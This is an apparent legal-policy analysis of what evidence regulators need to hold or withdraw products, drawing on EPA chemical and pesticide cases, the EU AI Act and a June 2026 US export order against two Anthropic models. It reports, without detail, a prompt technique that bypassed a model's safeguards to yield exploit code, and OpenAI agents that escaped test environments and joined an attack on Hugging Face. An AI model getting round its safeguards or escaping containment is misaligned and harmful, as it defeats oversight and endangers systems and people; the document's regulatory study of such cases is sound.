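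It is less certain that "may present" sets as low a threshold in section 5. The testing rule cost the manufacturers money but left EHA on sale, whereas a section 5 order can keep a chemical off the market. The court gave little weight to cases about prohibitions because Congress had deliberately set a lower threshold for testing. A company could use that reasoning to argue that the same phrase should require stronger evidence when the result is a restriction. The EPA could reply that Congress used the phrase in both sections and kept it in section 5 when it rewrote the law in 2016. The EPA's argument looks stronger, but the 1988 decision doesn't settle the question.

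The court also deferred to the EPA's reading because it found the statute ambiguous and the reading reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that kind of deference in 2024 but left earlier decisions standing. An agency defending its reading of a new AI statute couldn't rely on such deference.

A lawsuit over a 90-day hold on an AI model could easily end long after the hold itself, unless a court moved unusually fast. In the EHA case, the manufacturers sued in December 1986, and the court refused to pause the rule. They submitted the last test results in June 1988, four months before the court ruled. The court could decide the case only because exporters of EHA still had to file notices.

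### What else the EPA had to prove to ban asbestos

In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), another federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, accepted that asbestos dust can cause lung cancer but still rejected a ban on asbestos. The EPA had worked on the rule for ten years and reviewed more than 100 studies. It estimated that banning almost all asbestos products in stages would save 148 or 202 lives, depending on the method of calculation, at a cost of roughly $450 million to $800 million.

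The law required only a "reasonable basis to conclude" that asbestos presented an unreasonable risk, and substantial evidence to support the rule. But it also required the EPA to use the "least burdensome" restrictions that would give adequate protection. The court said the agency therefore carried a heavier burden when it sought to ban a product than when it sought to regulate it.

The EPA failed mainly because it had studied too few alternatives. It compared a ban with taking no further action, and didn't calculate how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace controls would save. The court wanted the EPA to start with the mildest option and move on to stricter ones, checking the costs and benefits of each.

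Some of the EPA's figures made the ban look hard to justify. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives at a cost of $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million per life. The EPA answered that the ban would save more lives after 2000, but it hadn't estimated how many. The court said the EPA could use such uncounted benefits to decide a close case, but not to justify a ban regardless of cost.

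The judges also worried about what would replace asbestos. Some products had no adequate substitute, and some likely substitutes were known to cause cancer. The EPA had refused to assess the harm from those substitutes, so the court couldn't tell whether the ban would make workers safer. The agency offered to grant waivers if no substitute appeared, but the court objected that this would shift the burden of proof to manufacturers, when the EPA was supposed to justify the ban.

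The heavier burden thus required the EPA to prove more things, but not to prove each one more firmly. A complete legal standard for an AI prohibition should probably specify whether the government must make the same kind of comparison. Evidence that a model can break into computer systems doesn't show that limiting it to vetted customers would be inadequate. Nor does it show that a prohibition would help much if users could switch to a rival model with the same abilities and weaker safeguards.

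Congress has since removed much of what defeated the asbestos ban. According to Rothschild (2024), some EPA staff and environmental groups blamed the ban's failure on the requirement for cost-benefit analysis. Democrats' top priority in the 2016 negotiations was to remove this analysis from the risk finding. In return, they agreed to let federal rules override more state restrictions on chemicals, as the industry had long wanted.

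The 2016 act also dropped the least-burdensome requirement. The EPA still considers costs when it chooses how to restrict an existing chemical, but the restrictions must eliminate the unreasonable risk. The Second Circuit later upheld a ban on retail sales of methylene chloride, a toxic solvent, calling it a "reasonable means" to that goal. An agency could face the asbestos problem under an AI statute only if Congress wrote a similar comparison into the law.

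### When the EPA can suspend a pesticide

With limited exceptions, nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States unless the EPA has registered it. Registration is a license, and the applicant must show that the product "will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects on the environment". Those effects include harm to people. The EPA weighs them against the pesticide's benefits, which it does not do for a chemical's risk under today's section 5. An EPA emergency order in the Federal Register (2024) sets out the later steps and quotes the main court decisions on them.

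The company that holds a pesticide's registration (the registrant) carries the burden of proof "at all times", including after the product has gone on sale. If the EPA decides that a pesticide no longer qualifies, it can therefore start proceedings to cancel the registration without having to prove that the pesticide is dangerous. But the registrant can demand a full hearing before the registration is canceled, and the EPA assumed in 2024 that this would take at least 18 months.

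Sales can normally continue during the hearing. To stop them sooner, the EPA must suspend the registration, which requires a finding of "imminent hazard". In a 1972 case brought by the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, the D.C. Circuit interpreted this to mean "a substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two that cancellation would take. The court described suspension as a preliminary judgment about evidence and probabilities that leaves the difficult issues for the full hearing.

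The EPA acknowledged in its 2024 order that suspension requires more than cancellation: the harm has to be more likely, more immediate and more severe. *Dow Chemical v. Blum*, a 1979 district court decision, listed what the agency should consider:

- how serious the harm would be;
- how soon it would happen;
- how probable it is;
- what the public gains from continued use;
- how much information the EPA has when it decides.

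Suspension has its own hearing, which the EPA expects to take about four months. If that is too long to wait, the agency can issue an emergency order that takes effect at once. The court in *Dow* reviewed such an order by analogy with the 1972 test, asking whether there was a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the three or four months before a suspension hearing could finish. It compared the order to a temporary restraining order, which briefly keeps things as they are until a judge decides on a longer injunction.

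An emergency suspension is provisional. While the order remains in force, the registrant can request a rapid hearing limited to whether there is an imminent hazard. The registrant can also ask a district court to review the order immediately, but the court considers only whether the EPA acted arbitrarily or failed to follow the required procedures. The order expires after 90 days unless the EPA has by then issued a notice that it intends to cancel the registration.

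Tying the danger to the length of the proceedings oddly makes it easier for the EPA to show an imminent hazard when its proceedings are slower, even if the pesticide is equally dangerous. Suppose a pesticide has a steady 2% chance each month of causing a serious accident. The chance of at least one accident is about 30% over an 18-month cancellation, but only about 8% over a four-month suspension hearing.

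The EPA also describes the test differently, saying that a hazard is imminent if the risks of continued use during the proceedings appear to outweigh the benefits. A court in 1988 called this a "rough and ready balancing". A 1% chance of a disaster might outweigh the benefits of a marginally useful pesticide, but few people would call 1% a substantial likelihood. The EPA did not have to choose between the two versions in the DCPA case, because it believed that dangerous exposure was already happening.

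### The DCPA order

Growers used the weedkiller DCPA, sold as Dacthal, on crops such as broccoli and onions. The EPA had reason to think that it affected the thyroid in rats, and in 2013 it required AMVAC, the only registrant, to supply several studies, including one comparing the thyroid effects in pregnant animals and their fetuses. AMVAC submitted a preliminary report in May 2021. The EPA considered the report insufficient and in April 2022 filed a notice that it intended to suspend the technical product, the form used for manufacturing. AMVAC delivered the full study that August.

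The study found that DCPA lowered thyroid hormones in fetal rats at a daily dose of 1 milligram per kilogram of the mother's body weight. A dose ten times higher had no harmful effect on the mothers' thyroids. In people, disrupted thyroid hormones before birth can impair a child's brain and motor skills for life. A pregnant worker might notice nothing wrong, and her family would probably never connect the child's difficulties with a pesticide.

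In May 2023 the EPA published an assessment that compared these doses with the amounts people were likely to absorb. The agency started from 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, the dose that had no effect on fetal rats, and wanted human exposure to be at least 100 times lower, to allow for differences between rats and people and among people. Any exposure above 0.001 milligrams per kilogram a day was therefore a concern.

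For workers who mixed or applied the weedkiller, exposure exceeded that level in 37 of 39 scenarios, even with the strongest available protection. By itself, exceeding such a cautious limit mainly shows that the product isn't known to be safe. But the EPA also estimated that some workers absorbed as much as 2.42 milligrams, more than twice the dose that had affected fetal rats, which made the case for likely harm much stronger.

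The EPA then spent almost a year discussing changes with AMVAC. The company cancelled some products, offered to drop uses on turf such as golf courses, and proposed limits on how much weedkiller each worker could handle. In April 2024 AMVAC said it had voluntarily stopped selling its last product for growers. The EPA replied that it couldn't enforce this, that the company could resume sales at any time, and that growers still had supplies. The agency also concluded that no practicable combination of precautions would remove the imminent hazard.

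On August 6, 2024, the EPA suspended every DCPA product and prohibited growers from using their existing stocks. It estimated that without DCPA, growers of specialty crops such as bok choy and kale could lose up to 20% of their gross revenue, but shoppers would hardly notice. The EPA (2024) said it had not taken this kind of emergency action in almost 40 years.

The evidence was strong but indirect. The results for DCPA itself came from rats, and the EPA admitted that scientists don't fully understand how thyroid development in young rats differs from that in young humans. The legal test for an emergency is how soon people will suffer harm, not how recently the agency discovered the danger, so the EPA's 15-month delay after publishing its risk assessment did not by itself rule out an emergency. But AMVAC could reasonably have replied that the EPA had time to hold a suspension hearing in those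 15 months.

### Is the difference whether the product is already on sale?

One natural explanation for these rules is that the government needs less proof to keep a product off the market than to remove one already on sale. Before sale, no customers rely on the product and no workers earn their living by making it, so keeping back a safe product does less harm. That harm is *D* in the calculation used earlier for starting and extending holds.

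The asbestos case offers some support. In November 1991 the Fifth Circuit clarified that the EPA's ban survived only for products that nobody was manufacturing, importing or processing when the agency issued the rule on July 12, 1989. Those products had once been sold, but banning them did not disrupt any current business.

Other parts of the law fit the explanation less well. EHA was already in use, but the EPA needed only a more-than-theoretical suspicion because it was ordering tests, not stopping production. DCPA was on sale when the EPA moved to suspend the technical product over a missing study. The agency relied on its power to demand data, so it didn't have to find an imminent hazard. A product already on the market can therefore face suspension for missing information, at least if the government has told the company what to provide and waited for it.

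For pesticides, too, the burden of proof stays with the registrant after sales begin. The EPA needs to find likely serious harm mainly when it wants to stop sales before a cancellation hearing is complete. After the hearing, it can end sales permanently based on a less severe danger.

This reverses the idea that a longer restriction should always require stronger evidence of danger. The hearing makes this easier to defend because the registrant can challenge the evidence before permanently losing its license. Whether a product is on sale matters, but so do the action the government wants to take and whether the company has had a chance to respond.

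### Where a held AI model belongs

A model that has never been released looks more like a new chemical than a registered pesticide, because no hospital or software company has built its services around it. If Congress made release conditional on a review, it would have a good argument for allowing a short hold based on doubt about safety. Without that condition the comparison is weaker, because section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act prohibits manufacture of a new chemical until the EPA has made a finding.

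The line is harder to draw when a developer releases a model gradually, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. The first partners may come to rely on the model before the public has access.

Under Section 5, the EPA can designate a "significant new use" of an existing chemical, and a company must then go through the review before starting that use. To decide what counts as significant, the agency considers factors such as the amount involved and whether the new use would change how, or for how long, people are exposed to the chemical. An AI law could likewise treat a public launch as a new use of a model that already had a few customers. The government could then hold the launch under the lower standard, but would need stronger evidence to take the model away from those customers.

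Publishing a model for anyone to download might justify a separate review even if the public could already use it through the developer's website. Downloaded copies don't run out, and the government may not know who has them. With the pesticide DCPA, by contrast, the EPA could order growers to stop using the supplies in their barns, and those supplies would eventually run out or expire.

The fact that a model is unreleased is a much weaker reason to keep extending a hold, because it is as true on day 300 as on day 1. Section 5 has this weakness because the statute sets no end date for an order based on insufficient information. The same gap in the data could support the order for years unless the company runs the missing study.

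The pesticide test would avoid extensions based on doubt alone, but Congress couldn't safely copy it word for word. If an AI model had a 2% chance each month of causing a disaster after release, the chance during a three-week extension would be only about 1.4%. An official who had to show a substantial likelihood of harm in those three weeks would fail, even if the risk over the following years was very high. For a model that nobody could recall, the test should cover all the harm an early release could cause, including harm after the extension would have ended.

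## The EU AI Act: "serious and substantiated concern"

The EU AI Act allows a regulator to seek to take an AI model off the market, but it creates no routine pre-release hold, so a developer can launch a model in the EU without waiting for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to examine it. The Commission's main powers under the Act apply to models already on the market, so they resemble the EPA's powers over a pesticide on sale more than its review of a new chemical. Unlike a pesticide company, an AI developer doesn't need a license to start selling.

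The Act covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Their developers have had obligations since August 2025, but until August 2, 2026, the Commission's AI Office could only engage with them informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The Office can now compel them to cooperate. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027, to comply, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

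The strictest obligations apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the danger that a highly capable model could do large-scale harm in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyberattacks, loss of control and biological incidents as examples.

### From an alert to a withdrawal

The table quotes the condition for each step the Commission can take. The quotations come from the Commission's online texts of *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93*.

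| Article | Step | Condition | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | The scientific panel sends the AI Office an alert | "Reason to suspect" a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk | How likely or severe the risk must be |
| 91 | The Commission requests information | The information is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" | Any suspicion of danger |
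| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model to check compliance | The information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient" | How much would be sufficient |
| 92 | The AI Office evaluates the model "to investigate systemic risks" | The model belongs to the systemic-risk class | Any suspicion about this particular model |
| 93 | The Commission requests better safeguards | "Necessary and appropriate", and an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" | How likely the harm must be |
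| 93 | The Commission requests that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model | "Necessary and appropriate" | Any level of danger, standard of proof or earlier evaluation |

The panel that can send an alert consists of independent experts appointed in June 2026. "Reason to suspect" is among the lowest standards of proof, but the risk must be concrete, so a general worry that powerful models are dangerous wouldn't be enough. The Commission can also evaluate a model without an alert.

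When the European Commission evaluates a model, its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it demand the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) and as much access as the developer's own employees have. The developer must provide access by a deadline, but the AI Office has no deadline for finishing the evaluation. Because the model normally stays on sale in the meantime, delay helps the developer, whereas it would hurt the developer during a pre-release hold.

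"Serious and substantiated concern" is better understood as a standard of proof than as a risk threshold. A concern is less than a finding that the risk exists, but it has to rest on evidence from the evaluation, so the standard is probably close to reasonable grounds. "Serious" could refer to the strength of the concern or to the gravity of the harm, and no court has yet decided which. If the model in the 30-day example were on sale in the EU, the attack in the hacking test might well meet the standard once examiners had ruled out a fault in the test. The unfinished biology test would not, because a missing result can't substantiate a concern.

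### Does withdrawing a model require more evidence?

Read literally, Article 93 requires less evidence for withdrawing a model than for mitigating its risks. The Commission needs an evaluation and a serious, substantiated concern before it can request mitigation, but the clause on withdrawal mentions neither.

Withdrawal may be exempt from the test that applies to mitigation because it also serves as a remedy for breaches unrelated to danger. Article 93 separately lets the Commission request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation and copyright. If a developer refused to provide the documentation, the Commission might want the model withdrawn without having to show that it was dangerous. But this doesn't explain why the exemption should extend to withdrawals for safety reasons.

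The words "necessary and appropriate" probably close most of the gap. Withdrawal is hard to call necessary if better safeguards would remove the risk, and EU law's general principle of proportionality requires authorities to choose the least onerous measure that would work. To justify withdrawal, the Commission would therefore also have to prove that milder measures were inadequate, much as the EPA had to when it tried to ban asbestos. But Article 93 does not require stronger proof of the danger itself.

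A developer can also avoid the question by proposing safeguards during a "structured dialogue" with the AI Office. The Commission may then make them binding and declare that there are no further grounds for action.

These measures are all formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

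### Interim measures could work like a hold

The Commission also has a faster power. Article 5(3) of its procedural rules lets it order interim measures before it opens proceedings for a fine, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". Such an order has two main conditions. The matter must be urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and there must be a "prima facie finding of an infringement", meaning that the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act.

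Under the second condition, danger alone isn't enough to justify an order. In practice, a model's danger will often be evidence of a breach, because developers of models with systemic risk must reduce that risk. But a developer could defeat the order by showing that it had done everything the Act required, even if some risk remained.

It is doubtful whether the Commission could use this power to stop a first launch. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer could therefore argue that an unreleased model can't have infringed the Act. The Commission could reply that an order "preventing" a model from reaching the market would be of little use if it could only be made after launch. The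 Act's wording doesn't settle the matter, because "making available" includes both the first supply of a model and every later one.

Commission statements differ on how the rules apply to models still in development. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said on December 1 that developers may not continue to develop, market or use a model with unacceptable systemic risk (Infostart's *Uniós biztos*, 2026). In October, an unnamed Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* took a narrower view, saying the Commission would not apply the rules during testing unless a model escaped and affected the EU market.

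A developer might also challenge the Commission's power to order a model off the market. The AI Act authorized the Commission to write detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that lead to fines. Such an order arguably goes beyond procedure, especially since Article 93 provides only for requests.

The procedural rules set no end date for interim measures. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires comparable measures to run for a specified period, though the Commission may renew them. Developers have some protection under Article 94 of the AI Act, which applies safeguards from EU product law. If an authority acts before hearing the company because the matter is urgent, it must hear the company as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review its decision, but Article 94 does not require further reviews at regular intervals.

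### What the Commission had done by December 2026

So far the Commission appears to have used only its power to request information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, outside testing and the monitoring of models after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

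On November 6 the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped from test environments. In the best-known case, more than 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). If so, an information request may not produce enough evidence for a substantiated concern, in which case the AI Office would have to test the models itself.

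The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed to those questions, but mentions no formal alert. Virkkunen said that the first actions are always requests for information and that investigations could follow. A dispute about the Act's reach may come first, since lawyers were already contesting it when *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) covered the inquiry in October.

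### Pfizer and the precautionary principle

If a developer challenged a restriction, an EU court would probably apply the precautionary principle, which lets authorities act against a serious risk before scientists have established whether it is real. The courts developed the principle mainly in cases about health and the environment, so applying it to AI models would be new.

The leading case, *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers put in animal feed to promote growth. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, withdrew the drug's authorization in 1998. It feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to the drug and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people, making related medicines ineffective. The EU's own scientific committee had reviewed evidence from Denmark and concluded that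 the drug posed no immediate risk to public health there.

Pfizer, the only producer, asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the ban while the case was pending. The court's president refused in June 1999, ruling that economic interests could not outweigh public health (Court of Justice of the European Union's *Press Release No 48/99*, 1999). The court rejected all of Pfizer's claims on September 11, 2002.

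The court held that authorities may act before anyone has fully demonstrated that a risk is real or how large it is. As Segnana's *Precautionary Principle* (2002) discusses, the court did not require a risk assessment to provide conclusive proof. But the scientific data available at the time had to provide adequate support for the risk, and a "purely hypothetical" risk, based on conjecture, was not enough. This standard looks fairly close to the "more-than-theoretical" suspicion that the D.C. Circuit accepted for chemical testing, though the EU court accepted it for a ban.

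The Council was also free to reject its scientific committee's conclusion, provided it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. In the companion case about another feed antibiotic, the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the committee had given no opinion on the drug. The court allowed action without an opinion only in exceptional circumstances and with other guarantees of scientific objectivity. By the same reasoning, the Commission would probably struggle to defend a safety withdrawal under Article 93 if it had skipped the evaluation without a good reason.

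The precautionary principle doesn't necessarily lower a threshold written into a statute. In *Fidenato* (2017), Italy had banned growing a genetically modified maize under a law that required an evident likelihood of serious risk. The Court of Justice ruled that Italy couldn't rely on general precaution to avoid that condition. The Commission may therefore be unable to use the principle to weaken "serious and substantiated concern". It has more room to apply the principle to withdrawal, for which Article 93 sets no threshold of its own.

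### Does precaution ask producers to prove the impossible?

Critics object that producers can never overcome a ban under this principle, because uncertainty justifies the ban and science never removes all uncertainty. Mondaq's *And You Thought Tariff Based Trade Barriers Were a Curse* criticizes EU officials for restricting biotech foods because nobody can guarantee the absence of harm "someday", and presents Pfizer as an example of policy following public opinion instead of science.

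The court in Pfizer accepted part of this argument. It said that zero risk does not exist, because nobody can prove scientifically that an additive poses no present or future danger. The authorities therefore had to carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed and show that it gave them enough evidence of a risk, but Pfizer did not have to prove that virginiamycin was perfectly safe.

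The measure also had to be proportionate. A ban could fail if it was inappropriate for its purpose, if a milder measure would have protected people adequately, or if its disadvantages were out of proportion to its aims.

These safeguards offer fairly weak protection in court. On complex scientific questions the judges looked only for a manifest error, so a producer with the better scientific argument could still lose. The safeguards may be weaker still for AI, because researchers know much less about how laboratory tests predict harm after release than they do about antibiotic resistance. An attack that recurs in fresh runs is evidence about the model tested, but a forecast that its successor will probably be more dangerous is much closer to conjecture unless someone has tested the successor.

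### Provisional measures need a review

EU food law adds a review requirement that matters for repeated extensions. Under Article 7 of Regulation 178/2002, authorities may take provisional measures if they have assessed the available information and identified a possible harm to health, but scientific uncertainty remains. The measures must be proportionate, and the authorities must review them "within a reasonable period of time". The length of that period depends on the nature of the risk and the kind of information needed to resolve the uncertainty.

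In the 30-day example, this standard would let the official extend the hold for the biology test if there was already some evidence of a biological risk. The review should come when the result is due, in about three weeks. If the test had finished by then, the official would have to decide based on the result. If nobody had started it, a second extension on the same ground would be hard to defend. Clinical holds on drug trials have no such check.

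However, Article 7 sets no maximum duration for provisional measures and doesn't make them lapse if a review is late. A review can also end in renewal. The virginiamycin ban shows how long a provisional measure can last. The Council told the Commission to re-examine the ban by the end of 2000, but it was still in force when the court ruled in 2002. The EU went on to prohibit all antibiotics used as growth promoters from 2006.

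The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 7 for models. A developer facing an open-ended interim order could cite the food rule as an example of what proportionality requires, but a court wouldn't have to follow it. Legislators who wanted that protection would have to write it into the law, preferably with a date on which the restriction ends unless the authority has completed its review by then.

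## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, American officials stopped Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which normally govern what companies may send abroad, rather than under a law written for AI. Within hours, no customer could use either model, even inside the United States.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both run on the same underlying model, which the company says can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards to block dangerous hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

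On the evening of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. The company would need a license "until further notice" before giving any foreign person access to either model, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The restriction covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company couldn't check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

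### What an is-informed letter does

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a license for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new regulation (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Just Security reports that the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and does not publish them. Those letters usually concerned specific buyers, whereas Lutnick's covered every foreigner.

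The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, administers these regulations. The table breaks section 744.22(b) into the four parts of a legal standard.

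| Part | What section 744.22(b) and the related licensing rule provide |
|---|---|
| Harm | Use by military-intelligence bodies of listed countries such as China, Russia and Iran, or in certain military equipment that supports them |
| Likelihood | An "unacceptable risk", which the regulation doesn't define |
| Standard of proof | None stated |
| Burden of proof | None stated for the order itself, but BIS reviews license applications with a "presumption of denial" |

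BIS had to find an unacceptable risk that the models would serve particular foreign intelligence services. That harm is narrower than one would expect from the public argument about the models. A criminal gang using Fable 5 to shut down a hospital wouldn't count, however likely the attack was. The rest of the standard is very loose, since an official could call even a small risk unacceptable if the possible damage was great enough.

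The second ground was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies "by informing a person that a license is required". According to the text on FindLaw, these controls apply to technology that the government has identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one (S&P Global, 2026). His statement is hard to reconcile with section 4817 unless the government had already identified the technology. Kessler may have meant that section 744.22(b) was enough on its own, because it requires no such process.

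Section 4821 of the U.S. Code exempts export-control functions, with narrow exceptions, from the main procedural and judicial-review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, so most of the ordinary rules for challenging an agency don't apply. Vanda could ask a judge whether the FDA had rationally connected its evidence to its decision, but Anthropic would have had no clear right to such a review. The exemption doesn't remove the comment period in section 4817, because that comes from the export statute. A company could still argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

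There was a serious argument that the order exceeded existing export-control law. Between 2009 and 2014, BIS issued three advisory opinions saying that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the model's weights. In January, the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover such access.

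The government could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by collecting enough of its answers, a technique called distillation. Rozenshtein also thought some answers might themselves count as controlled technology, for instance if they helped someone build a cyberweapon. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any dangerous category of answers.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. It claimed that the government had exceeded its authority under the export statute and two others, according to MLex (2026). The controls ended a week later, which probably left the court with little reason to decide whether they were lawful.

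### The evidence about the safeguards

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to US officials, according to press reports cited in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

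In his letter, Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries would obtain the models, as Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters. The regulation requires this finding, but Lutnick gave no facts to support it. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, defended the order in more detail. He said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and imposed the controls only after it refused. He also said the technique allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon".

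Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the night of the order, says that the government had given it "only verbal evidence" of a narrow way around the safeguards. Anthropic had also seen a written report that it believed was the basis for the order, but the government had not told the company what specific danger it was worried about. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that withdrawing models over flaws this small would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

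Anthropic's later tests supported its first argument. It reported that the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own less capable models. If those results are right, the reported technique gave a Chinese intelligence officer almost no capability that wasn't already available from a Chinese company.

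However, Anthropic was testing its own product, and outsiders can't repeat the tests without the Amazon report. Its first statement also described only minor vulnerabilities and didn't mention the exploit code. A narrow flaw can also be a sign of worse ones. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos 5, and Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a technique that unlocked a wide range of them. Mayer Brown, which was skeptical of the order's scope, accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding some factual basis.

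The Amazon report was probably adequate evidence of a gap in the safeguards. It is much more doubtful that the report was adequate evidence of an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign intelligence services, because that risk depends on who was likely to exploit the gap and what they would gain. The government may have had classified evidence on those questions, such as signs that a foreign service was trying to use the model, but it hasn't said so publicly.

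On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the missing information. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) asks for the factual basis for the finding, the technical evaluations behind it, the "evidentiary thresholds" and the criteria for removing the restriction. It also asks when officials first raised the problem with Anthropic and whether they gave the company a chance to fix it. The answers to those two questions would help settle whether the order was a last resort, as Sacks said.

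A different dispute shows why access to the government's evidence matters. Earlier in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned federal agencies from using its products. The government had to submit its administrative record in the lawsuit over those actions, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California called that record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The public cannot tell whether the record for the export order is stronger or weaker.

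### How Anthropic got the models back

The Commerce Department eased the restriction in two steps. On June 26 Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place for some partners to use Mythos 5. Axios reported that the department dropped the license requirement for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction.

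Restoring the model with weaker safeguards first fit the legal question, which was whether the models would reach foreign intelligence services. A list of vetted users addresses that risk more directly than a filter on what the public can ask. The arrangement resembles the FDA's partial holds on drug trials.

To get Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, the department's own experts thought highly of the old safeguards, whose weakness had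 apparently prompted the order.

Anthropic also made four commitments when it announced the end of the controls:

- to give the government early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them;
- to tell officials quickly about significant ways around its safeguards;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

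The first two commitments relate to the problem Amazon reported, because they would help the government find and understand similar flaws. Computing power for government research has much less to do with whether Fable 5 was safe to restore. Some of the commitments continued earlier cooperation, and neither side has said whether any of them was a condition for lifting the controls.

The controls ended on June 30, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The word "approve" fits poorly with the government's executive order, signed four weeks earlier, which had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

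### Who had to prove what

The order lasted less than three weeks, but because it had no end date, it was legally a prohibition with an exception for licensed users. Like the EPA's emergency order against the weedkiller DCPA, it took effect before the company had a hearing. But the EPA's order would have lapsed after 90 days unless the agency took a further step, whereas the export order needed no further action from Lutnick to stay in force.

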